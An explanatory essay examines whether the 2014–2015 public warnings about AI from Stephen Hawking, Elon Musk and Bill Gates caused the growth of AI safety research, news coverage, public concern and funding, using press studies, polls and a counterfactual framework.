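# Did the 2014–2015 AI Warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates Change What Researchers and Funders Did?

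## The warnings of 2014–2015 and the causal question

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems, including future ones much more capable than today's, under control and doing what people intend. At the start of 2014, very few people did this for a living, and most worked at two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. The investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were key early donors, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

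The same chronology lists much more by the end of 2017: the founding of the laboratory OpenAI, a new research centre at Berkeley, a widely read agenda of technical problems, and grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, both from Open Philanthropy. In between, from April 2014 to January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each warned publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity.

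The growth that followed the warnings is hard to credit to the three men, because they spoke while AI was advancing fast and people who already worried about it were getting organised. In January 2015, AI experts also met in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter on research priorities, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research. These events are easy to confuse with the warnings, but a conference and a donation can have effects that a remark to a journalist does not.

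### What the three men said

Hawking's warning came first. In April 2014, the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), which he wrote with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It appeared as the film *Transcendence*, about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, opened in cinemas. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the leading AI textbook. Tegmark and Wilczek are physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek has a Nobel Prize. The British newspaper The Independent ran nearly the same text on 1 May, under a headline that began with the name of only one of the four authors, Stephen Hawking.

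The four wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and that "it might also be the last". They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They compared the general attitude to that of a civilisation that learns superior aliens will arrive in a few decades and replies that it will leave the lights on. They also appealed for research, complaining that little serious work went on outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tegmark, Tallinn and others were then setting up in Boston.

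Musk's best-known contribution was a tweet. In early August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. He added that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced it with the date 3 August, along with a second tweet in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (Other outlets date the first tweet to 2 August, a gap that time zones would explain.)

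On 24 October, at an MIT aerospace conference, an audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI and what he thought of it. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he replied that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some regulatory oversight, and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon."

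Hawking gave his most famous warning about AI on 2 December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about an upgrade to the software he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. He added that a machine able to match or surpass humans could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and thought humans would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

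Gates gave the last of the three warnings on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates answered. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed his answer in full. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he thought, machines would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

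Apart from the April article, these were short remarks, and three of the most quoted were answers to questions and contained no research proposal. Gates's answer came after the open letter and Musk's gift (Quartz mentions the gift in the same story), so it cannot have caused either. Of these warnings, only Hawking's and Musk's could have contributed to the January events.

### Where the warnings came from

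Hawking had held his view since at least 2001. In September of that year, the website KurzweilAI.net asked him for the exact wording of his comments to the German magazine *Focus*, because the press had garbled them. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, passed his reply on to a mailing list. It included the sentence "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." Hawking compared computers, which doubled their speed every 18 months, with changes to the genetic code, which take 18 years to show results, and he wanted people to develop direct connections between brains and computers. The Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* includes a Financial Times report in which he made the same comparison years later, in nearly the same words. Neither FLI nor CSER existed in 2001, and Bostrom's book came out 13 years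 later, so none of them can have given Hawking the idea.

They did give him company and occasions to speak. Vice reported in January 2013 that Hawking had joined the board of the Cambridge project that became CSER. In May 2014 Moss (2014), writing for the university's philosophy faculty, described Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* records that Hawking was also a founding member of FLI's scientific advisory board, and Tegmark was one of FLI's founders. So three of the April article's four authors advised one of the institutes it recommended, and one of the three, Tegmark, was launching another. The article reads more like members of the field making their case with a famous physicist's name on it than like a famous physicist alerting the field to a danger.

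Musk's case is more mixed. He named Bostrom's book in his tweet, which he sent before the book's American release, due on 1 September according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Yet he already had some version of the worry. In June 2014, before Oxford University Press published the book in Britain, he told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes that remark to explain why he had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build a program that could think like a person. Bostrom may have strengthened Musk's fear and given him something to recommend, but is unlikely to have created that fear.

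Membership of the institutes' boards is weaker evidence in Musk's case than in Hawking's. The University of Auckland's blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (1 September 2014) lists Musk among CSER's advisers, and by January 2015 he was also on FLI's board, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. But when CSER announced his arrival, it noted that he had already spoken about the risks of advanced AI, so it may have recruited him because of what he had said.

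Gates cited Musk in his Reddit answer, so his warning was partly an echo of Musk's. Two months later, on 29 March 2015, the two men discussed AI at the Boao Forum, an annual business and political meeting in China. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015) reports that Gates praised Musk there for investing in AI. Gates also said he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence*, and called FLI's new research programme "absolutely fantastic", a phrase Tegmark (2015) repeated in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*. Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence* lists Bostrom's work as an influence on Gates's concern about existential risks. That is plausible, but Gates's dated recommendation came after his warning, and he may have recommended the book because it agreed with views he already held.

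This matters because of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect helped to produce the supposed cause. Here the supposed cause is the warnings, and the supposed effect is the growth of AI safety as a field, meaning a body of researchers with shared problems, lasting posts, funders and places to publish. If the small field of 2013 recruited Hawking and supplied Musk with his reading, then some of the influence ran from the field to the famous men. The warnings came before most of the growth, but the organising came before both, so the order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the growth. In May 2014, three months before Musk's tweet, FLI's volunteers were already planning to bring AI researchers together to draw up safety guidelines and make the subject more mainstream. They would have tried to do this whether or not Musk tweeted.

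Even with reverse causation, the warnings could still have had an effect. Suppose Tegmark and his colleagues wanted Hawking's name on the article so that newspapers would print it, and it worked. Then Hawking's fame helped get the article printed, even though using it was someone else's idea. But the field was already active and the warnings came partly from within it, so its later growth can't all be attributed to them.

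### Bostrom's book as a rival cause

*Superintelligence* makes the effect of the celebrities' warnings harder to isolate, because the book could have changed minds on its own. Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might be very hard to control, partly because most goals, once translated into code, lead to consequences that nobody foresaw or wanted. Musk's tweet warned of the danger without giving these reasons, which a computer scientist deciding whether to spend years on the problem would presumably want.

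The effect of Musk's tweet is difficult to separate from that of Bostrom's book from the outside. The book ranked seventeenth on the New York Times list of science bestsellers in August 2014, the month of the tweet, according to Wikipedia. Some buyers must have heard of it from Musk, but nobody knows how many. If a researcher read the book because of the tweet and then changed subjects, the warning deserves some credit, but not if she would have read it anyway. Weekly sales figures from before and after 3 August would help, as would asking researchers how they came across the book.

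People inside the field were no better at telling the causes apart. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, opened the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in late 2014 by attributing the media buzz to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book together. FLI's newsletter of 27 November, by Galef (2014), pointed readers to a New York Times article featuring all three men and a Financial Times article with thoughts from Musk and Bostrom. Because journalists wrote about them as a group, counting news stories is unlikely to show which of them brought the attention.

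### The world in which they stay silent

To claim that the warnings had an effect, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if Hawking, Musk and Gates had not made them and everything else had stayed the same. In that counterfactual, Bostrom still publishes *Superintelligence*, the experts still meet in Puerto Rico and write their letter, and deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data, the method behind most recent progress in AI) still improves at the same pace.

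Take yearly spending on AI safety research as an example, and write Y for the amount. The effect of the warnings in 2016 is

Y₂₀₁₆(warnings) − Y₂₀₁₆(silence).

Only the first of these numbers exists. What a historian can observe is the change since 2013, before anyone spoke, and that change has two parts:

Y₂₀₁₆(warnings) − Y₂₀₁₃ = [Y₂₀₁₆(warnings) − Y₂₀₁₆(silence)] + [Y₂₀₁₆(silence) − Y₂₀₁₃].

The rise in funding after 2014 is the sum of the warnings' effect and the growth that was coming anyway. Crediting the whole rise to Hawking, Musk and Gates assumes that there would have been no growth without them, which is a strange assumption about a field that already had donors, a new institute and a major book on the way. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that the warnings had no effect because other causes existed.

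In the silent world, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek can still publish their April 2014 article without Hawking. The comparison is therefore between the article with his name on it and the same article without it, perhaps in a less prominent place. Musk also still gives $10 million to reduce the threat from AI, which he thinks is the greatest facing humanity, but never mentions it to anyone. That is odd to imagine, but necessary to isolate the effect of speech. Hawking's and Musk's signatures on the open letter are a borderline case, and it is simplest to treat them as part of the letter and leave them in place.

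A broader question is what would have happened if Musk had never become interested in AI risk. This counterfactual removes his tweets, his gift and his part in founding OpenAI, so the estimated effect is bound to be larger. Much of the disagreement about Musk's influence may come from some people answering this question and others answering the narrower one.

The three warnings also weren't independent, so their effects can't simply be added together. Gates referred to Musk, and the BBC's story about Hawking quoted Musk too. If Musk had said nothing, Gates might have given a blander answer, and the BBC would have had a less newsworthy trend to report.

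### What else was happening

A confounder is a third factor that could have produced both the warnings and the later change, and there were several candidates. If progress in AI alarmed both Musk and AI researchers, for instance, they would have become worried at about the same time without influencing each other.

| Date | Event | Connection with the warnings | What it could have changed by itself |
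|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; a deep-learning program wins the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin; phone assistants spread | Hawking and his co-authors gave rapid progress as a reason for taking AI seriously | Researchers' and funders' sense of urgency |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, a London company that aims to build general-purpose AI | The purchase made very capable AI look like a serious business project a few months before the first warning | News coverage, investment, and concern among people in the industry |
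| April 2014 | *Transcendence* opens | Hawking's article begins with the film | News coverage and public interest |
| May 2014 | FLI holds its launch event at MIT | Tegmark and Hawking belonged to it | The conference, the letter and a grant programme |
| June 2014 | The organisers of a contest announce that a chatbot has passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human | Some reporters mentioned it alongside Hawking's BBC remark | News coverage |
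| July–September 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in Britain, then in the United States | Musk recommended it in his tweet | The views of researchers and donors |

The Turing-test story, which City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* brought into its report of the BBC interview, probably explains a few headlines and little else, since the test required the program to fool only 30 per cent of the judges. *Transcendence* gave newspapers a reason to write about AI in one month. The advance of deep learning is the serious problem, because it affected everyone at once, lasted for years, and gave AI researchers reasons for concern that had nothing to do with Hawking's interview.

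Press interest in the subject also predated the warnings. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers and found that CSER had brought the phrase "existential risk" to media attention in 2012, when some tabloids called CSER the centre for Terminator studies. Hawking and Musk added to existing coverage, so an estimate of their effect has to start from that level.

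Other causes, most obviously the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, came too late to have prompted the warnings, so they are not confounders in the strict sense. They still make a before-and-after comparison less reliable, especially over a longer period. This is a reason to look closely at the first weeks and months after each warning, and to look at other cases, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired* about dangerous technologies.

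### What could have changed, and how

Whether the warnings "worked" depends on which of at least four outcomes is measured. Media volume is the number of news items or posts on a subject. Public belief is what people who do not work on AI think of its dangers. Researchers' conduct is what AI scientists choose to study, publish and sign, and funders' conduct is where foundations, companies and governments put their money. A change in one outcome does not imply a change in another. Newspapers could cover the dangers of AI for a year while every laboratory continued its work unchanged, or a few donors and professors could change course after private conversations that no newspaper heard about.

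Through attention, respectability or money, a warning from a famous person could change what researchers and funders do. Attention starts with the press. Communication scholars use the term agenda-setting for the power of news coverage to determine which issues people think are important. The theory is more about which subjects people think about than about what opinions they form. Someone could therefore read about Hawking's remark, come to see AI risk as important, and still conclude that Hawking was wrong.

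If the warnings worked by this route, coverage should have jumped within days of each one, by more than the film or the book could explain, and some people should report that they first learned of the subject from the news and then acted on it. The MIT remarks and the BBC interview are useful for checking the timing because both were unplanned answers given on known days. The case for this route would be weaker if each jump faded within weeks, or if most of the people who later entered the field already knew about the problem before 2014. A lasting rise in coverage with no change in what people did would show only that the warnings had put the subject on the public's agenda.

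A researcher may be privately worried about AI but keep quiet because colleagues would think the topic sounds like science fiction. If Hawking and Gates voice the same worry in public, the topic becomes more respectable and speaking up is less embarrassing. Good evidence for this effect would be researchers or grant officers who report that they had wanted to work on the problem and that the warnings made it possible to say so, or internal documents in which a funder cites Hawking or Gates to show that the topic isn't crankish. Evidence against it would be researchers who found the warnings embarrassing, or who say that they were reassured instead by Russell or by the other AI scientists who signed the open letter. There is some reason to expect this second pattern, because Hawking was a cosmologist, Musk built cars and rockets, and neither had any standing in computer science. The April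 article carried Russell's name as well as Hawking's, so even a researcher who found it reassuring might have been persuaded by Russell's standing as a textbook author.

Musk's own gift is poor evidence that the warnings affected funding. He both warned about AI and gave money for AI safety because he believed AI was dangerous, and he would have given the same $10 million if the warnings had never been made. The warnings affected funding only if they led someone else to give, such as a foundation that opened a new programme or a wealthy reader who first donated to MIRI because of Gates's answer. Grant files that list the warnings as a reason would support this, especially if the donor was new to the subject and the money had not just been moved from one AI safety group to another. Files showing that a funder was already investigating AI risk before August 2014 would count against it, though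 the warnings might still have brought a decision forward by a year or two.

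## News coverage, social media and public opinion

If the warnings worked by drawing attention to AI, their first effects should be visible in newspapers and on social media. Talk of AI as a threat to humanity rose sharply on Twitter around the end of 2014. But coverage of AI in the New York Times had been increasing since 2009, and the few polls that repeat a question suggest that public worry about AI rose mainly around 2023.

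### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed every article that the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They kept only the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each paragraph on how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. One of the fears was "loss of control" of powerful AI systems, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

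A paragraph counted as expressing a fear if at least one worker marked it that way. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI. It caught every true case they knew of, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two marks removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the true cases. The figures for rare fears are therefore fairly noisy.

As a share of everything the Times printed, coverage of AI fell from 1987 to a low in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's article. Fast and Horvitz don't know why it climbed, but they note that neural networks had just begun to do well at language and perception, and that a front-page story had just described a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he isn't a neutral judge of its influence. Still,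 the 2009 article they quote described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, so Times readers could already have known that some experts worried about this.

The fear of losing control also became more common, appearing in more than three times as large a share of AI articles in recent years as in the 1980s. The celebrities had some part in this, since one of the 2015 articles that Fast and Horvitz quote is about why Musk and Hawking were worried. But the whole archive contains only 231 mentions of the fear, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few extra stories about Hawking could change a year's figure a lot. The figures are also yearly, so *Transcendence*, Bostrom's book and most of the warnings fall into a single data point.

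To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of posts about losing control of AI changed much as it had in the Times. This makes it less likely that the trend was a fashion among the newspaper's editors, but the two sources aren't independent because Reddit users read and share newspaper articles.

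### How a warning spreads

Twitter data gives more precise timing, and the researchers who studied it were guided by the social amplification of risk framework. Roger Kasperson and other American researchers proposed the framework in 1988 to explain why people sometimes react strongly to hazards that experts consider minor and ignore ones that experts consider serious.

The process starts with a signal, such as an accident or a scientist's announcement. The signal then passes through "stations", the framework's term for the people and organisations that relay it, including scientists, reporters, activists and friends. Each station selects part of the signal, adds an interpretation and makes it stronger or weaker. The public's perception of the risk then depends on how much information people receive, whether experts disagree, how dramatic the story is and what images it brings to mind. People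 act on that perception, such as by avoiding a product or demanding a law. Their reactions have secondary effects far beyond the original harm, such as regulation, higher insurance costs and a loss of trust in institutions, and these can become new signals. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

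Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman, two researchers in Brazil, applied this framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study how the public came to link AI with risk. They found that people mostly associated AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced it to experts who had taken public positions, and concluded that these experts had done more than actual disasters to change how people saw the risk of AI. They cite disasters such as the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, to which automated trading contributed, and the faulty software that cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 2012.

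This is the best evidence that the warnings changed what people talked about. Musk's MIT remarks and Hawking's BBC interview both fell in that quarter, whereas *Transcendence* had opened in April and Bostrom's book had been on sale in Britain since July. A burst of interest caused by the film alone should have come earlier. The book is harder to rule out, because people take time to read and discuss it. The open letter and Musk's gift followed in January, when the association was still spreading.

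The more the posts about experts focused on Russell, Bostrom or the scientists who signed the open letter, the less of the change can be attributed to the celebrities. Neri and Cozman note that reconstructing how the idea spread would take a network analysis, which would trace a claim from one account to the next. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the concern originated with Hawking or whether he brought a much larger audience to a worry that MIRI and Bostrom had been expressing for years.

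Neri and Cozman also count new companies, new institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects of the perceived risk. If they are right, the warnings affected much more than discussion on Twitter. But Twitter posts can't establish this, and CSER and FLI both existed before the fourth quarter of 2014. Evidence about later institutes and policies has to come from the people who paid for them or wrote them.

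Existential risk dominated discussion of AI's risks, but not discussion of AI in general. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared Twitter posts about AI by ordinary users and by AI experts. Both groups were optimistic about AI's progress, but the experts were more negative than the ordinary users. If the celebrities had frightened laypeople but not specialists, the ordinary users should have been more negative.

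### What most of the coverage was about

Other studies of the press put the start of the boom later than 2009, the year Fast and Horvitz gave. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed this research and found that its clearest result was a large increase in reporting on AI starting around 2014 to 2016. That timing fits the warnings better. But in one of the studies, about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018 alone. Remarks from 2014 are unlikely to have caused a surge four years later, when companies were selling AI in phones, cars and speakers. The studies also overlap, since six of the most comprehensive ones took most of their articles from the New York Times.

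Most of the studies in the review found that coverage of AI was generally favourable but became slightly less so over time. Fast and Horvitz counted two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over the 30 years they studied, and the numbers of both increased after 2009. So a newspaper article about AI in 2015 was more likely to be about driverless cars or medical diagnosis than about extinction.

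*An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets a few years after the warnings. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, almost twice as many as relied on academics. Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles, a large share for one person. But by 2018 he was also in the news for Tesla's self-driving features and for OpenAI, so 12 per cent is only an upper limit on the share that mentioned his warnings.

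Nerlich's search of the news database Nexis went beyond British articles to English-language news from around the world. It found more than 2,000 articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The number rose sharply from around 2017, rather than in 2014 or 2015. But a search for that phrase misses many stories about the warnings themselves, because Hawking had spoken of the end of the human race and Musk of an "existential threat". "Existential risk" was the institutes' own term, so her graph may show when journalists picked up their vocabulary. In the British articles, she noticed that Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, alongside those of Bostrom and Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER.

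### What the public believed

Opinion polls are the obvious way to check whether the increased coverage changed people's minds, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The first useful polls on AI and extinction came after the warnings had begun, so there is no good measure of opinion from just before them.

The earliest poll came within two weeks of Hawking's BBC interview. YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) reports what Americans thought of his prediction that AI could end humanity. Even with the story fresh, only 27 per cent thought that it probably would, and 50 per cent thought that it probably would not. People under 30 were much more likely to agree with the prediction than people over 65 (38 per cent to 17 per cent).

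Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015 and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, 44 per cent in total. These answers may overstate public fear, because only 12 per cent of respondents had read or heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35 per cent had heard nothing at all.

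The Monmouth poll also allows a rough test of whether news made people worry. Worry about human existence was about as common among people who had heard a lot about AI (44 per cent) as among those who had heard a little (42 per cent) or nothing (47 per cent). But college graduates were more likely to have heard a lot, and they were also much less worried (28 per cent, against 54 per cent of people with a high-school education or less), so the group that had heard a lot should have been less worried than the others. Perhaps the news frightened some people in that group, or perhaps people who were already worried paid more attention to the news.

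In Britain, poll results depended heavily on how the question was asked. In March 2016, Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* reported a YouGov survey for the British Science Association, with more than 2,000 responses. In it, 36 per cent thought that the rise of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60 per cent expected AI and robots to cause unemployment. But when YouGov asked Britons that same year to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 5 per cent picked robots or AI. Many people agree that AI is a threat when a pollster suggests it, but put nuclear war or climate change first when they have to choose.

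For this reason, only polls that repeat the same question can show whether beliefs changed. Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 question in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found that 55 per cent were worried, 11 points more than in 2015. The two polls' margins of error, 3.1 and 5.7 points, combine to about 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise could have happened at any time in the eight years between the polls.

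YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial...* (2023) shows that the British figure rose only from 5 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent in February 2022, then jumped to 17 per cent in 2023. Support for government planning against threats from robots and AI grew more steadily, from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023, so nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT's release.

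Other survey series started too late to cover the warnings, but they show when opinion changed afterwards. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed between 2021 and 2022, then rose by 14 points in 2023. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked again in November, in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023), and YouGov (2025) reports two more results.

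| Question | 2015–2016 | 2021–2022 | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (US, Monmouth University) | 44% (April 2015) | – | 55% (January) | – |
| AI would do more harm than good (US, Monmouth University) | 42% (April 2015) | – | 41% (January) | – |
| AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction (Britain, YouGov) | 5% (2016) | 7% (February 2022) | 17% | – |
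| More concerned than excited about AI (US, Pew Research Center) | – | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% | 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (US, YouGov and earlier YouGov polls) | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |

None of these series rules out a jump in 2014, before the first measurement. Monmouth's only older figures come from a 1987 survey by the polling firm Cambridge Reports, which asked the same question. In that survey, 39 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, almost the same as the 42 per cent in 2015. The share expecting more good than harm changed more, falling from 20 per cent to 11, but the data don't show when in those 28 years it fell.

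Europe has a better baseline, though for robots rather than AI in general. Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* combines three waves of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, with 80,396 respondents in 27 countries. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average opinion of robots fell from 6.20 in March 2012 to 6.01 in December 2014 and 5.79 in March 2017. It fell by about 0.07 points a year up to December 2014 and 0.10 a year afterwards. Robohub reported the first part of this decline as a fall in the share of Europeans with a positive view of robots, from 70 per cent in 2012 to 64 per cent in late 2014. The decline was probably under way before the warnings, though they might explain why it was slightly faster afterwards.

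The Eurobarometer's more specific questions suggest that Hawking and Musk had even less influence. Comfort with having a robot's help at work hardly changed between 2012 and 2014 (5.09 to 5.00), then fell to 4.17 by 2017. But between 2012 and 2017, people became slightly more willing to let a robot operate on them, which presumably would not happen if they had been persuaded that machines might take over. Worry about jobs explains this pattern better, and that worry had many sources besides Hawking and Musk.

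People still worry about AI taking jobs. In a poll by YouGov (2026), 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and a recent University of Zurich study found that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026). In December 2014, 27 per cent had also told YouGov that AI probably would end humanity. The questions and samples differed, so the match proves little, but it doesn't suggest that many more people now expect extinction. The share who say they are "concerned" is higher, perhaps because a person can be concerned about a disaster without thinking it likely.

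### Did attention fall back?

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his main example. In the first stage, a problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and in the fourth they become discouraged or bored and their interest declines. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began. Downs added that institutions and programmes created while interest was high often survive into this stage and still have an effect.

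A spike in coverage of the warnings that vanished by 2016 could still have mattered if someone had used those months to start an institute or approve a grant.

Coverage of AI as a whole kept growing after 2015 instead of following the cycle. The studies in Ryazanov and colleagues' review show growth up to 2018, and the one that finds a later decline puts the peak in that year. The trend in attention to existential risk is less clear. Nerlich's count rose from around 2017, but the share of Britons naming AI as a likely cause of extinction stayed close to 5 per cent until 2022. Both can be true if newspapers printed more articles about the danger but few readers changed their minds.

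Downs's cycle also depends on the alarm not being constantly renewed, but Musk kept renewing it. In July 2017 he called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. AlphaGo's victories also gave journalists new reasons to write about AI. It is therefore impossible to tell how long the 2014 warnings would have held people's attention by themselves.

ChatGPT's launch had a much larger effect on news coverage than anything visible in 2014 or 2015. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 popular English-language news sites and found that coverage rose tenfold in the six months after the launch and associated AI more closely with danger. Extinction was still only one of the risks covered. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted the risks in news from six countries between 2022 and 2024 and found that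 social, economic and environmental harm was the most common category.

### What timing can and cannot show

Suppose that Cₜ is the number of news stories about the dangers of AI in period t. A standard way to look for the effect of an event is to fit a trend and add a jump at the date of the event. With a film, a book and a set of warnings, the model is

Cₜ = a + bt + f·Fₜ + k·Bₜ + w·Wₜ + eₜ.

Here a + bt is the existing trend and eₜ is random variation. Fₜ is 0 before the film and 1 afterwards, and Bₜ and Wₜ are defined the same way for the book and the warnings. f, k and w are the sizes of the three jumps, and w is the one of interest.

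All three variables change from 0 to 1 in 2014, so yearly data can show only their combined effect, f + k + w. If stories rose by 100, the warnings might account for all of the increase or none of it. Quarterly data such as Neri and Cozman's are more useful because the film, the book and the autumn warnings fall in different quarters, and daily data would be more useful still.

A lasting change is much harder to attribute, even with daily data. A book can have its effect slowly, as people read and recommend it, so the effect may not appear as a jump in July. One event can also contribute to another, as when Musk's tweet sent people to Bostrom's book, and k then includes some of the effect of the warnings. Fiction makes attribution harder still. *Ex Machina*, in which an intelligent robot outwits the men who keep it locked up, opened in Britain in January 2015, the same month as Gates's answer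 and the open letter. In a later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Neri describes how films, television and comics combined with Hawking's and Musk's public warnings to shape people's fears.

One improvement would be to compare AI with another danger that the same institutes studied but that no celebrity took up in 2014, such as engineered diseases, which CSER also worked on. If coverage of AI risk had risen much faster than coverage of engineered diseases from October 2014, the institutes' general publicity work would be an unlikely cause. Progress in deep learning would remain a possible cause, because it made only AI more newsworthy.

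## The records of private funders

Funders provide better evidence than newspaper readers because they record what they paid for, when, and sometimes why. The conference and letter of January 2015 helped bring Musk and Open Philanthropy, two large sources of money, into AI safety. The evidence that the warnings influenced any funder is much weaker. The best is a few words written by Open Philanthropy's head in 2016.

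### A conference, a letter and a gift

The meeting FLI's volunteers had been planning took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, with help from FLI and CSER. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organisers included all three founders of DeepMind, along with Russell, Horvitz and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Participants spent most of their time on economics, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in a Sunday afternoon session on an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people.

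FLI kept journalists out of the meeting, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Musk was addressing researchers rather than the public, so his talk doesn't belong with the warnings of 2014, whatever he said. Neither Hawking nor Gates was on the programme.

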